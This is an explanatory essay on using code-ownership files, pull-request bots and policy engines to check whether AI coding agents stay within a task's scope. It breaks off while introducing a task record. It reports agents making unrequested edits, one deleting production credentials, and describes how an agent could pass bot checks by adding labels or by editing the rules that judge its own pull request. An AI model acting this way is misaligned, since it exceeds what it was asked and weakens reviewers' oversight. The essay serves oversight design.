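# Ownership files, pull-request bots and policy engines as precedents for checking the scope of AI-written code changes

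## What are these gates, and why compare them with a check on an AI agent's scope?

A gate is any rule or approval that can stop a proposed change from entering a shared codebase. A company might require someone from the payments team to approve every edit to payment code, or refuse any change that fails its tests. Programmers built these gates to manage one another's work, but changes written by AI coding agents now go through them too. These agents are programs that take a task in plain English, then read files, run commands and edit code on their own. Few of the gates check whether the author of a change did only what the task called for.

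### From an edited file to merged code

A team keeps its code in a repository, which is in effect the project's folder plus the history of every file in it. Someone who wants to change the code saves edits to a branch, a parallel version of the project, without changing the main version. The diff is the list of lines and files that the branch would add, remove or edit.

When the work is ready, the author opens a pull request, a proposed change that stays open for review until somebody merges or rejects it. On the code-hosting site GitHub, each pull request has separate tabs for the description and discussion, the results of automated jobs, and the diff, as GitHub's *About pull requests* explains. The diff compares the branch with the point where it split off from the main code, so it mostly shows this author's edits and leaves out what colleagues have merged since. The description is free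 text, so an author can write "fix rounding" even when the diff changes much more than that.

A reviewer then reads the diff, leaves comments, and either approves it or asks for changes. Meanwhile, automated jobs build the software and run its tests, and each job posts a pass or fail result, called a status check, on the pull request. A critical review or failed check can block the change only if the change is going into a protected branch, a line of development that accepts only changes that meet set conditions. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists the conditions a team can switch on, including a minimum number of approvals, approval from the code owners (the people the team has named as responsible for the files being changed), and passing particular status checks. Once the pull request meets the conditions, someone merges it, which adds the edits to the code that everybody else builds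 on.

These restrictions are not absolute. By default, GitHub exempts the repository's administrators from them. A skipped job also counts as a success, even when the team requires that check, according to GitHub's *Status checks*.

An agent's pull request goes through the same steps, usually with one person handling it. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study of 25,264 agent pull requests from mid-2025, 78.9% of which were each handled by a single developer.

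### A refund fix that edits five files

Suppose a shop's refunds sometimes come out a cent short, and a developer gives an agent the task "fix the rounding error in refunds". The agent opens a pull request that edits five files.

| File | What the agent did | Relation to the task |
|---|---|---|
| src/payments/refund.py | Corrected the rounding | Asked for |
| tests/payments/test_refund.py | Added a test for the corrected amount | Plainly required |
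| src/payments/ledger.py | Refactored the ledger code | Neither |
| requirements.txt | Added a new library | Neither |
| .github/workflows/deploy.yml | Changed the deployment job | Neither |

Refactoring code means reorganising it without intending to change what it does. The file requirements.txt lists the outside libraries that a Python project installs, and deploy.yml contains the instructions for the automated job that puts merged code on the live servers. In this example, the rounding fix is right and all the tests pass, but the fix doesn't need the new library because Python already has a module for exact decimal arithmetic.

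### What counts as out of scope

The scope of a task is the set of edits it asks for, plus those it plainly requires. An out-of-scope edit is one that the task neither asks for nor requires, whether or not it does harm. (In GitHub's own documentation "scope" means a group of permissions attached to an access token, which is a different thing.)

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give a formal version. Let *A* be the set of actions that the user's prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. An action is overeager, their word for out of scope, when it meets two conditions:

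1. it lies outside *A*; and
2. it changes the state of the system, or reads from a place marked in advance as sensitive, such as a folder of access keys.

Every edit in a diff changes a file, so the second condition always holds in a pull request, and we only have to decide what belongs in *A*. The explicit part is easy enough to identify, but the implicit part depends on what programmers expect of one another, and their conventions differ.

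Google's *Small CLs*, a guide for its engineers, asks for one self-contained change per CL (short for changelist, Google's word for a pull request). Related tests belong in the same CL, and a refactor usually belongs in a separate one. The guide allows small cleanups, such as fixing a local variable's name, and lets developers and reviewers decide when a refactor needs its own CL. By this standard, test_refund.py is in scope and the refactor of ledger.py is not.

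The open-source project Mercurial is stricter about cleanups. In its guidance, the project counts a bug fix and an unrelated typo correction as more than one change, and treats an "and" in the description as a sign that the author should split the work. But it also acknowledges that a bug fix will often involve several logical steps, such as pulling out a helper function and then rewriting part of it. So an edit to ledger.py would have been in scope if the faulty rounding had been in a helper there, and nobody could tell that from the file's name.

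*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of boundary violations by coding agents, uses yet another rule. It marks a run as a violation if the agent modified any existing file without being asked to. Read literally, that rule would count the edit to test_refund.py against the agent, although a reviewer at Google would probably send back a pull request that lacked it. The definition of scope includes the words "plainly required" to cover cases like this one, and applying them takes some judgment.

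Counting files does not replace this judgment. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, drew tasks from several standard benchmarks. The changes that resolve the tasks touched an average of 1.18 files in one benchmark of bug fixes and 5.22 in another that mixes fixes, new features and refactors. Editing five files is ordinary for some kinds of work but surprising for fixing a rounding error. A file count can also miss an out-of-scope edit, because the edit can be inside a file that the task names. Patel and colleagues found that agents sometimes add an extra input check that raises an error where the human version of the same function has none. If the refund agent had done this in refund.py, the list of edited files would not have revealed it.

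### Scope, correctness and harm

A change can be correct but out of scope, as in the refund example, or in scope but wrong, as when an agent edits only refund.py and botches the arithmetic. Do and colleagues score correctness and scope separately. On their code-writing tasks, Anthropic's agent Claude Code, running a 2025 model, missed the objective in 1% of runs. It made unnecessary changes to the computing environment, such as installing packages, in 9.83% of runs and created files nobody had requested in 4.67%. Tests that check only the objective would have passed nearly all of those runs.

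Sometimes the extra edits break the change. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a task from the astronomy library Astropy, where the issue asked for one new argument to a function that writes tables. A model working alone solved it with a 24-line patch. A second set-up, in which a reviewer model and a critic model discuss the work with the main agent, produced a 32-line patch that failed the hidden tests. The reviewer had asked what would happen if a user called a separate reading function, the critic did not reject the question as beyond the issue, and the main agent added code to handle it. This is a single case, but the sequence is plausible because each step looked like diligence.

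Whether a change is harmful is also separate from whether it is in scope. The refactor of ledger.py may well be an improvement, whereas Qu and colleagues describe how Claude Code, asked to tidy a folder, deleted the rubbish and also the only copy of a set of production passwords and keys. Both refactoring the file and deleting the credentials were out of scope, but neither involved bad intent. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) distinguish overeagerness from sabotage because an overeager agent is still pursuing the user's goal. They continued real coding sessions with three recent models, which averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 (least concerning) to 10 (most concerning), suggesting that most overreach is mild.

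The main reason to hold back even a harmless edit is that it makes review harder. Harold's *In Praise of Small Pull Requests*, a short piece of advice to Google's engineers, asks whether a reader would notice a single reversed condition in a 40-file pull request that does several things. The same reader would probably catch it if that condition and its test were the only changes. An unrequested refactor of the ledger takes reviewers' attention away from the refund fix, and the pull request's title gives them no reason to look for ledger bugs.

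Human programmers also mix unrelated edits into bug fixes, which researchers call *tangling*. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020) collects counts from earlier studies. One study found tangling in 297 of 1,296 bug fixes from eight projects. In another, 140 of 498 file changes made during bug fixes (28%) contributed nothing to the fix. A strict scope check would therefore flag a good deal of ordinary human work too.

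### What the existing gates know about a change

The gates that teams already run judge a change by its paths and metadata: which files it edits, how large it is, who wrote it, who has approved it and which checks have passed. They usually have no record of the task, so they can detect that a change touches a sensitive place but not whether the task gave a reason to touch it. For example, a rule that demands extra approval for anything under .github/workflows/ treats an agent's edit to deploy.yml the same way whether the task was to fix refunds, which would put the edit out of scope, or to repair the deployment job, which would make the edit the purpose of the task.

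A written task does not always supply that fact either. "Fix the rounding error in refunds" names no files and sets no limits, and Qu and colleagues observe that users rarely list what is off-limits. They tested Claude Code on pairs of prompts that were identical except for a passage stating what the user had authorised. The agent overstepped in none of the runs with the passage and in 17.1% of the runs without it. Every scenario contained a trap, such as a file the agent might wrongly delete or credentials it had no reason to read, so the results do not show how often the agent would overstep in everyday work. They do suggest that most of the difficulty lies in what the task leaves unstated.

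So the comparison is partial, because a scope check needs information that path rules don't. But it would also act on an open pull request, and its warnings would go to the same reviewers, who can read, ignore or bypass them. There are years of evidence from the older gates on how reviewers respond to such warnings.

The gates are ownership files, rule bots and policy engines. An ownership file, such as GitHub's CODEOWNERS, sits in the repository and maps paths to the people responsible for them. A rule bot, such as Danger, runs fixed rules on each pull request and posts comments or a status check. A policy engine, such as Open Policy Agent, applies an organisation's written rules to structured data about a change and returns a decision for another system to enforce. The important parts of their record are how soon people stop reading warnings that keep proving useless (alert fatigue), how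 often they merge a change without meeting a gate's condition (bypassing), and how many of the flags are correct.

### Precision and recall

Being right in this sense has two measures. Precision is the share of flagged changes that really have the problem. Recall is the share of changes with the problem that get flagged. Take an invented scope check that looks at 1,000 pull requests, 100 of which contain an out-of-scope edit:

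| | Has an out-of-scope edit | Has none |
|---|---|---|
| Check flags it | 80 | 70 |
| Check lets it through | 20 | 830 |

Precision here is 80 out of 150, or 53%, and recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Reviewers notice the low precision because nearly half the flags waste their time, but they don't see the 20 missed changes until something breaks.

Neither recall nor precision means much alone. A check that flags every pull request has a recall of 100% and, in this example, a precision of 10%. Qu and colleagues report that their automatic rules reached a recall of 1.00 against a second annotation of 50 samples. The rules therefore missed nothing the annotation caught, but recall doesn't measure how many runs they flagged wrongly.

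Precision also depends on how common the problem is, so it can change when a check moves from a benchmark to a real codebase. If only 20 of the 1,000 pull requests overstepped, the same invented check would still catch 80% of them (16) and wrongly flag about 8% of the rest (76). Precision would fall from 53% to 17%, and about five in six flags would be false alarms.

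## How do ownership files and protected paths decide who must approve a change?

An ownership file maps edited files to the people who own them. GitHub's version is a plain text file named CODEOWNERS. Each line gives a path pattern followed by one or more people or teams. GitHub added the feature in 2017, according to *How Google does code review*, a post by Graphite, which sells review tools. GitHub's launch post, *Introducing code owners*, credits the idea to the OWNERS files of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser.

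The shop in the refund example might have a file of three lines:

```
*                @lead-dev
/src/payments/   @shop/payments
/.github/        @shop/platform
```

The asterisk matches every file, so the lead developer owns whatever the other two lines don't cover. The payments team owns the payment code. The platform team, which looks after deployment, owns the folder of automated jobs.

### From a path to an owner

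When someone opens a pull request, GitHub looks for an ownership file named CODEOWNERS in .github/, then in the repository's top folder, then in docs/, and uses the first one it finds, as GitHub's *About code owners* explains. It reads the copy on the base branch, which is the branch the pull request would change. So if the refund agent had also rewritten CODEOWNERS to make its own developer the owner of everything, the rewrite would not have affected who reviews this pull request. It would affect the next one after being merged, so GitHub advises teams to name an owner for the CODEOWNERS file itself. If the shop keeps the file in .github/, the platform team already owns it.

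GitHub then compares the path of each edited file with the patterns. A slash at the start ties a pattern to the top folder, and a slash at the end makes it cover everything inside a folder, however deep. The pattern `docs/*` matches docs/getting-started.md but nothing in its subfolders. Patterns are case-sensitive, so a line for /src/Payments/ would match none of the shop's files.

If several lines match a file, only the last one counts. The path src/payments/refund.py matches both the asterisk and the later line /src/payments/, so the payments team owns it, not the lead developer. If someone moved the asterisk to the bottom of the file, the lead developer would own the whole repository and the other two lines would do nothing. A team that wants two owners for one folder has to put both on the same line, because a second line with the same pattern replaces the first. A line can also have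 a path and no owner, in which case anyone with write access can approve changes to that path.

When one line lists several owners, approval from any of them is enough. If the shop wrote `/src/payments/ @shop/payments @lead-dev`, either one could approve the change, and CODEOWNERS has no way to require both.

### Who owns the five files in the refund change

| File | Patterns that match | Owner | Relation to the task |
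|---|---|---|---|
| src/payments/refund.py | `*`, `/src/payments/` | Payments team | Asked for |
| tests/payments/test_refund.py | `*` | Lead developer | Plainly required |
| src/payments/ledger.py | `*`, `/src/payments/` | Payments team | Neither |
| requirements.txt | `*` | Lead developer | Neither |
| .github/workflows/deploy.yml | `*`, `/.github/` | Platform team | Neither |

The test goes to the lead developer because the payments team's pattern covers src/payments/ and not tests/payments/.

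If the agent had made only the fix and its test, the pull request would have gone to the payments team and the lead developer. The workflow edit adds a second team, which is useful because someone who understands deployment will now see the edit and may well ask what it has to do with refunds. But the other two unrequested edits add no new reviewers. The ledger refactor has the same owner as the fix, so one approval from the payments team covers both files, and the new library has the same owner as the test.

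Suppose the shop flagged every changed file whose owner differs from the owner of refund.py. It would correctly flag the new library and the workflow edit, but it would also wrongly flag the test and miss the ledger refactor. Counted by file, precision and recall would both be two in three, though the layout is invented for this example.

The shop could divide its code more finely, for instance by giving ledger.py to an accounting team. The refactor would then bring in a new reviewer, but so would a refund fix that had to change a rounding helper in the ledger. A file's owners are the same whatever the task, because ownership records who is responsible for the code. An agent can do far more than anyone asked without leaving one team's folder, or it can edit three teams' folders because the task requires it.

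### Requesting a review is not requiring one

Everything above only determines whom GitHub asks to review a change. GitHub sends the request automatically when the author opens a non-draft pull request or marks a draft as ready for review. If the owner ignores the request, the merge can still go ahead.

An owner's approval is required for merging only if an administrator turns on "Require review from Code Owners" in a branch protection rule or a ruleset, GitHub's newer collection of conditions. Otherwise, where a rule requires one approval, any contributor with write access can give it. *Default Branch Should Limit Code Review to Code-Owners*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), points this out and rates the missing setting as a low-severity problem. In the shop, a colleague who had never worked on payments or deployment could approve all five files if the setting were off.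 With it on, the pull request can't be merged until the payments team, the lead developer and the platform team have approved it.

If an agent pushes more commits in response to review comments, an earlier approval can remain valid unless the team has chosen otherwise. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes two remedies. With the stricter one, GitHub records the diff when a reviewer approves it and dismisses the approval if the diff later changes. The other keeps old approvals but requires an approval from someone other than the last person who pushed. GitHub recommends the stricter option to teams worried about someone adding unapproved content to an approved pull request.

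Anyone with write access can also dismiss a blocking review, for example when a platform engineer asks for changes to deploy.yml and then becomes unavailable. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) announced a setting that limits this power to chosen people, teams or apps.

### How an ownership file fails quietly

GitHub skips any line of CODEOWNERS with invalid syntax and applies the rest. If a typing mistake made the /.github/ line invalid, the asterisk would become the last match for deploy.yml, and GitHub would ask the lead developer to review the deployment job in a pull request that looked normal. Some of these mistakes are easy to make because CODEOWNERS borrows most of its pattern rules from gitignore, the format in which programmers list files to keep out of a repository, but doesn't support all of them. For example, CODEOWNERS doesn't support the exclamation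 mark, which in gitignore exempts a path from an earlier pattern.

An owner can also lose that role without anyone editing the file. GitHub assigns no owner if the person or team on the line doesn't exist or has too little access. A team must be visible and have its own write access, even if every member already has write access another way. So an administrator tidying up permissions could remove the platform team's access and unintentionally remove it as a reviewer. If the file reaches 3 MB, GitHub doesn't load it and requests no reviews from owners.

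GitHub highlights syntax errors to anyone who opens the ownership file on its site, and other programs can retrieve a list of them. A team can catch most of these faults by checking that list regularly, but someone has to think of doing it. The faults are worth catching because they all let a change go forward with the wrong reviewer or with none.

### Path rules in rulesets

GitHub now recommends rulesets over the older branch protection rules. Only one branch protection rule can apply to a branch, whereas several rulesets can apply together. GitHub's *About rulesets* gives the example of a branch where a ruleset requires three reviews and an existing protection rule requires two. GitHub enforces the stricter requirement, so a change needs three reviews. In a CODEOWNERS file, by contrast, a later line can override an earlier, stricter one.

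Rulesets can also depend on paths. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) introduced a rule that requires approvals from a named team when a pull request changes certain files, and GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) confirmed its full release on 17 February 2026. An administrator can list up to 15 teams, each with its own file patterns and zero to ten required approvals. If the number is zero, GitHub adds the team to the pull request so that it can see the change, but doesn't wait for its approval. One of GitHub's examples requires two reviews from the security team for any change to authentication files.

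CODEOWNERS can't express that second approval. The new rule also accepts exclusions, so a team can cover a folder but leave out its documentation. However, the rule works only with teams, and GitHub presents it as an addition to CODEOWNERS, which remains the place to record ownership and name individuals. Anyone with write access can edit a CODEOWNERS file, subject to whatever review the branch requires, while changing a ruleset takes administrator rights or a special permission.

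The shop would most obviously use this to require approval from two platform engineers for any change under `.github/workflows/`. That rule would add scrutiny to the agent's edit to `deploy.yml` without changing how the ledger refactor is reviewed.

A push rule is stricter because it rejects the edit before there is anything to review. GitHub's *Push Rules are now generally available, and updates to custom properties* (2024) gives workflow files as an example of what the rules can restrict. The rules apply to every push to a private or internal repository and to all its forks (other people's copies), but public repositories can't use them. *7 Cool Things You Can Do with GitHub Rulesets*, a blog post by ghsioux (2025), shows the settings for a push rule that restricts `.github/workflows/*` and exempts a single role.

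Under that rule, GitHub would reject the refund agent's push because one of its commits changes deploy.yml. The rounding fix would also be blocked until the agent removed the workflow edit. That is a good result for this task, and it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the edit. But when the deployment job does need repair, a reviewer can't let the change through by approving it.

GitHub's *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions* (2026) describes a feature, still in public preview, that lets administrators exempt specific paths from such rules. A team can, for example, block JAR files (packaged Java programs) everywhere except in the folder where a common build tool keeps its own. Because exceptions are defined by path, an administrator can't exempt a particular task.

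### Ownership by folder at Google and Chromium

Chromium lists owners in many files named OWNERS. Each file sits in a folder and names people who may approve changes there. An author needs approval from an owner of every folder the change touches, according to Chromium's *Code Reviews*. New owners should have been committers (contributors with the right to approve and submit code) for at least three months and should already have made substantial changes to the folder.

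An owner of a folder also owns its subfolders, unless an ownership file further down blocks inheritance with `set noparent`. If the shop used this system, with the lead developer in the top-level file and the payments team in src/payments/, the lead developer could still approve refund.py. Under CODEOWNERS, the more specific line removed that right. Chromium still encourages authors to choose the nearest owner, because that person probably knows the code better. It allows `set noparent` only for approved purposes, such as security review of the messages that the browser's processes send one another.

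An OWNERS file can also set a rule for a single named file. Chromium's top-level OWNERS file makes every committer an owner of DEPS, which lists the outside code the project pulls in, roughly as requirements.txt does in the refund example. So adding a dependency at Chromium can need less specialised approval than editing an ordinary folder, while another team might regard a new library as the most suspicious of the five edits. Ownership files record these local decisions, which no general rule about scope would reproduce.

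Chromium's Rubber Stamper bot can supply the code review for a clean revert, a change that only undoes an earlier one, but it never supplies the owner's approval. If it gave both, anyone able to create a revert could undo a security fix without involving another person.

Google separates the approvals further. *Software Engineering at Google*, a book by the company's engineers, lists three that every change needs, though one reviewer usually gives them all. A colleague confirms that the code is correct and does what its author claims. An owner confirms that it belongs in that part of the codebase. Someone certified in the programming language confirms that it follows the company's style. According to Google, the owner considers whether the code will be easy to maintain, whether it adds to the team's technical debt (shortcuts that will need fixing later), and whether the team has the expertise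 to look after it.

The colleague's approval comes closest to a scope check, because the colleague compares the code with a description of its purpose. But the change's author wrote that description. If the refund agent's description read "fix refund rounding and tidy the ledger", the diff would match it and still exceed the task. The book repeats Google's advice to keep other work out of a bug fix, and adds that extra edits make the change harder to test and undo. But reviewers have to apply that advice themselves, and none of the three approvals certifies that a change follows it.

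### Changes too wide for their owners

Ownership rules become impractical when one change, such as renaming a widely used function, touches thousands of files in hundreds of teams' folders. Google has a separate process for these changes, which Wright describes step by step in *Large-Scale Changes*, another chapter of the same book.

1. The author writes a short document giving the reason for the change and its likely extent. The owners of the code being replaced review the idea.
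2. A committee of about a dozen engineers discusses the proposal. It often assigns all the reviews to one "global approver", who has the right to approve changes anywhere in the codebase.
3. The author generates the edits, nearly always by program. A tool called Rosie splits them along project and ownership boundaries, then tests each piece and sends it for review.
4. The global approver runs a second tool that compares each piece with the expected pattern and approves those that fit. A person examines only the odd ones.

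Local owners can question a piece that affects their folder and can appeal to the committee, but they can't veto the whole change. Google began relying on global approvers partly because local owners tended to review these edits only cursorily. It now sends local owners the pieces where their knowledge of the code matters.

Chromium copied the process with some changes. *Chrome Large Scale Changes* recommends it for changes that cover more than about ten folders with OWNERS files, and requires it for those that split into 30 or more pieces, unless the same owners are responsible for all of them. Once the project's senior engineers accept a proposal, its author can temporarily override the need for owners' approval. A second person must still review every piece, but may spot-check them and approve the set in bulk. Before this, authors commonly got one main owner's review and listed the other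 owners as reviewers to follow later, because waiting for dozens of them took too long.

Unlike ordinary ownership, this route requires the author to state the purpose before making the edits, and people with authority over the code to agree to it. The reviewer then compares each piece of the change with what they agreed, so the whole process is very nearly a scope check. It works at Google because the pieces are almost identical, so a program can recognise one that doesn't belong. A request such as "Fix the rounding error in refunds" describes a single change that nobody has made before, so there is no pattern to compare it with.

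## What can a rule bot check on a pull request?

An ownership file uses only the paths of the edited files. A rule bot can also read a pull request's title, description and labels, so it can compare the files a change touches with what the author wrote about it. Two such bots are Danger, which runs whatever rules a team has written and reports the results, and Prow, which also collects approvals and merges the change.

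### How Danger runs

According to *Introducing danger.systems*, Felix Krause and Orta Therox created Danger in 2015. It now has versions in several programming languages. In *Danger*, Therox (2017) explains that an automated build could usually only pass or fail a change. That works for a broken test, but he also wanted milder feedback, such as a reminder to update the changelog (the list of changes a project keeps for its users). His growing team at Artsy wanted to add this sort of process, and on open-source projects he was tired of asking every occasional contributor for the same thing.

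A team writes its rules in a script called a Dangerfile. Danger has no default rules because, as Danger's documentation puts it, "we don't know your culture". Danger runs alongside the automated jobs that build and test each change, and Danger's guide describes what happens:

1. Danger checks that the build belongs to a pull request, and doesn't run if it doesn't.
2. It collects the diff and the pull request's details from the code-hosting site.
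3. It runs the repository's Dangerfile, then the organisation's shared one if there is one.
4. It posts a comment with the results, and its job passes or fails.

A Danger rule can use the files that a pull request creates, modifies or deletes, the number of lines added and removed, and the text of the diff for any file. It can also use the pull request's title, description, labels, author and existing reviews.

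A rule responds by calling one or more of four functions. `message` adds a note to the table of results in Danger's comment, and `markdown` adds formatted text below the table. `warn` adds a note marked as a low-priority problem without failing the job. `fail` gives a reason and makes the job fail, but GitHub blocks the merge only if the team has made that job a required status check. On Codefresh, a service that runs such jobs, the team must also add the `failOnErrors` option for the step to fail properly, according to Danger's *Getting Started*.

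### Three rules for the refund change

The shop could use this Dangerfile, written for the JavaScript version:

```js
import { danger, fail, warn } from "danger"

const pr = danger.github.pr
const description = (pr.body || "").toLowerCase()
const labels = danger.github.issue.labels.map(l => l.name)
const files = [
  ...danger.git.created_files,
  ...danger.git.modified_files,
  ...danger.git.deleted_files,
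]

// 1. Workflow files need a "deployment" label
const workflow = files.some(f => f.startsWith(".github/workflows/"))
if (workflow && !labels.includes("deployment")) {
  fail("A workflow file changed. Add the 'deployment' label.")
}

// 2. The description must mention a changed dependency
if (files.includes("requirements.txt") &&
    !description.includes("dependency")) {
  warn("requirements.txt changed. Explain the dependency.")
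}

// 3. Large diffs get a warning
if (pr.additions + pr.deletions > 600) {
  warn("This is a large change. Consider splitting it.")
}
```

Suppose the agent's description is "Fixes refunds that came out a cent short" and the pull request has no labels. The five edits add or remove 230 lines, including 170 in ledger.py and 7 in deploy.yml.

| Rule | What it finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow label | deploy.yml changed, no label | `fail`: the job fails |
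| Dependency mention | requirements.txt changed, no mention | `warn`: the job can still pass |
| Size limit | 230 lines, limit 600 | Nothing |

Danger flagged two of the three out-of-scope edits and did not flag the fix or its test. That is better than the ownership comparison, which also flagged the test. But the ledger refactor passes all three rules, because ledger.py is neither a workflow file nor a dependency file and the refactor doesn't take the diff over the limit. If the agent removed the other two unrequested edits, Danger would report nothing, even though the refactor would still be in the diff.

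A lower size limit would catch this pull request. Shopify's sample for its shared Danger rules warns above 200 lines, which this pull request exceeds. The limit of 600 comes from a sample on Danger's home page, while an example in Danger's *Reference* fails a diff only above 50,000 lines. The home-page sample displays a request to split a large pull request if it contains several changes, so it uses size as a rough sign of mixed purposes. Size is a poor sign here because a refund fix with 200 lines of new tests would get the same warning as the refactor, and a 30-line refactor would get none.

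The shop could also write a rule that flags any edit to ledger.py. Danger's own repository has a similar rule for one packaging file, which flags edits without failing the build. But a rule for ledger.py would have the same drawback as giving the file its own owner, since it would also flag edits that a task required. Searching the text of the diff works better when the team knows what to look for. For example, one of Danger's sample rules warns when someone adds a particular library, nokogiri, to a project. No equivalent phrase marks a refactor as unrequested.

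### How Prow collects approvals and merges

Prow is the bot that manages pull requests for Kubernetes, a large open-source system for running software across many machines. According to its documentation, Prow runs as a server that receives GitHub events and passes them to plugins. Danger instead starts afresh inside each build. People give Prow commands in comments. Short and Muñoz (2022), in *Prow and Tide for Kubernetes Contributors*, value this partly because everyone can see who asked for what.

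Kubernetes' *OWNERS Files* describes a process that separates review from approval:

1. Prow finds the nearest ownership files for the edited code, requests reviews and suggests approvers.
2. A reviewer checks the quality of the code and comments `/lgtm`, short for "looks good to me". Prow adds an `lgtm` label.
3. Approvers consider how the change fits with the rest of the project and comment `/approve`. Once they have covered every relevant ownership file, Prow adds an `approved` label.
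4. Tide, the part of Prow that handles merging, checks that the required labels are present and that there are no blocking ones. It runs any required tests one last time and merges the change if they pass.

According to Prow's *approve*, authors can't give their own pull requests the `lgtm` label, and Prow removes the label if anyone pushes a new commit. So if the refund agent added the ledger refactor after a review, someone would have to review the pull request again.

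According to the same page, Prow picks two reviewers at random, giving more weight to people responsible for files with more changed lines. If the weight is simply the number of lines, a reviewer for src/payments/ would have a weight of 182 in the refund example (170 lines in ledger.py and, say, 12 in refund.py), and a reviewer for .github/ would have 7. The .github/ edit is the most suspicious, but because it is short, it could easily go in without a specialist seeing it.

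Approval doesn't necessarily fix this. In Prow, as in Chromium, an owner of a folder can normally approve changes in its subfolders too. If the lead developer is in the shop's top-level ownership file, one `/approve` from them covers all five files. According to Kubernetes' *Pull Request Process*, many Kubernetes projects also count listed approvers as approving their own changes. If the agent worked under the lead developer's account in such a project, the only human step left would be an `/lgtm`, which any other member of the organisation can technically give. Tide would then merge the change once the tests passed.

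This shortcut makes sense when maintainers write their own code. The open-source project Knative tried to move from Prow's ownership files to GitHub's CODEOWNERS and listed CODEOWNERS' treatment of maintainers' pull requests like everyone else's as a major problem, according to the notes to *Lightweight (GitHub / GitLab runner-based) version of the Prow "LGTM" and "Approve" plugins*. But the shortcut assumes that the person who knows the code also wrote the change, which may not be true with an agent.

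### What a stated purpose adds, and who states it

Rule bots go beyond ownership files mainly because they can read some statement of a pull request's purpose. With the workflow rule above, the shop can treat an edit to deploy.yml differently depending on whether the pull request is described as being about deployment.

However, the author usually writes that statement. The refund agent could add the `deployment` label and put "Adds a dependency for decimal arithmetic" in the description. All three rules would then pass, although the diff would be unchanged. An agent instructed to get the checks passing could do this without being deceptive, since it could find the required label in the error message.

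Danger's examples include such exemptions. Authors can skip the changelog rule by writing "#trivial" in the title or description. Another sample fails a pull request that lacks test files, with a message explaining that writing "Skip New Tests" in the description will change the failure to a warning. Authors can also silence a particular result by writing "Danger: Ignore" followed by the result's text. Kubernetes blocks pull requests that have no release note, but an author can satisfy the rule by writing "NONE", as Kubernetes' *Adding Release Notes* explains.

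These exemptions are reasonable for Danger's intended purpose, which was to catch things people forget. A colleague who writes "#trivial" has at least thought about the changelog, and reviewers can question the claim. The dependency rule helps in the same way, because a reviewer who sees a new library mentioned in the description can ask why a rounding fix needs one. The rule makes the edit easier to notice, but someone still has to decide whether the task called for it.

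Bots can also derive some labels from the diff. Prow adds a size label based on the number of changed lines, and a project can have Danger add labels too, as GitLab's *Danger bot* describes. An author can't change the line count by rewording the description. But a label based only on the diff contains no information about the task, so it can't show that the diff went beyond the task.

A linked issue is more promising, because somebody else may have written it before the work began. Prow can be set to require a link to an issue in the description, unless an approver waives it with `/approve no-issue`. Shopify's sample also prompts for an issue number, and Therox suggests warning authors who leave out a reference to a task tracker. These rules check that a link exists, but they don't compare the issue with the diff. The refund agent could link to the right issue and still refactor the ledger.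 A Dangerfile could fetch the issue's text through GitHub's API, but the team would still need a rule for deciding which edits "fix the rounding error in refunds" permits.

Kubernetes has guidance on that decision, but it is written for people. Its guide, like Google's, tells authors to put unrelated fixes in a separate pull request. As a rule of thumb, work belongs in the pull request if it is directly related to the feature and nothing else. Authors should try splitting off work that somebody could find valuable on its own. The guide also requires the description to disclose any use of AI, which again relies on the author to fill in a field honestly.

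### An author can edit the rules too

Changing a Dangerfile can affect the current review, unlike changing CODEOWNERS. GitLab tells its developers to test a new Dangerfile by pushing the branch that contains it, so the job uses the author's version. With this set-up, the refund agent could raise the size limit from 600 lines to 6,000 and have the new limit apply to its own pull request.

The shop could reduce this risk by naming the platform team as owner of the Dangerfile and requiring that team to approve any changes to it. Danger can also load a Dangerfile from another repository, which would keep the rules out of the agent's branch. The workflow file that starts Danger would also need protection, because an author who can change it could point Danger at different rules or remove the job.

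### What happened when projects adopted review bots

*Quality Gatekeepers* (2021) includes an exploratory comparison of the monthly numbers of merged and unmerged pull requests before and after two open-source projects adopted a code review bot. The projects were Julia, a programming language, and CakePHP, a framework for building websites.

| Project | Merged per month | Not merged per month |
|---|---|---|
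| Julia | Rose (p = 0.0003, δ = −0.87) | Fell (p = 0.00007, δ = 0.87) |
| CakePHP | Rose (p = 0.001, δ = −0.76) | Fell (p = 0.00008, δ = 0.95) |

The effect size δ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently the months before adoption differ from the months after it. A value of −0.87 means the later months nearly always had the higher count. The median number of comments also rose on both merged (p = 0.01, δ = −0.56) and unmerged pull requests (p = 0.03, δ = −0.50).

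The differences are large, but the comparison can't show that the bots caused them. A project may adopt a bot while also recruiting maintainers or changing its review process, and the paper had no similar project without a bot for comparison. It used the results to form hypotheses for further study, and two projects are too few to settle them. The comment counts are especially hard to interpret because they include both useful discussion and noise.

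Even if the bots did increase merging, that could be good or bad for catching out-of-scope edits. Authors might have fixed more problems before review, or reviewers might have relied on a passing check and read less carefully. Either would increase the number of merged pull requests, but only the first would make an unrequested ledger refactor less likely to get through.

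## How does a policy engine decide whether a change may proceed?

A policy engine can apply its rules to any structured data, such as data describing a pull request, a server or a login attempt. It can also load other data alongside the change, which is useful for checking scope. A policy could compare the diff with a task record written by someone other than the change's author, whereas a Dangerfile usually has only the author's description to compare it with.

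Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine. People write its rules in a language called Rego.

### One decision, from input to output

An OPA decision takes four steps:

1. The caller, a program that needs a decision, sends OPA a query and some input, usually in JSON, a text format for structured data.
2. OPA combines the input with the rules and data it has loaded.
3. OPA evaluates the rules and returns a result, which can be a yes or no, a list of messages or other structured data.
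4. The caller acts on the result.

In the refund example, the caller would be an automated job on GitHub. The job asks GitHub which files the pull request changes and saves the answer as changed_files.json. GitHub returns more about each file, but this rule needs only the paths:

```json
[
  {"filename": "src/payments/refund.py"},
  {"filename": "tests/payments/test_refund.py"},
  {"filename": "src/payments/ledger.py"},
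  {"filename": "requirements.txt"},
  {"filename": ".github/workflows/deploy.yml"}
]
```

Suppose the shop also has a task record, task.json, which lists the files the agent may edit:

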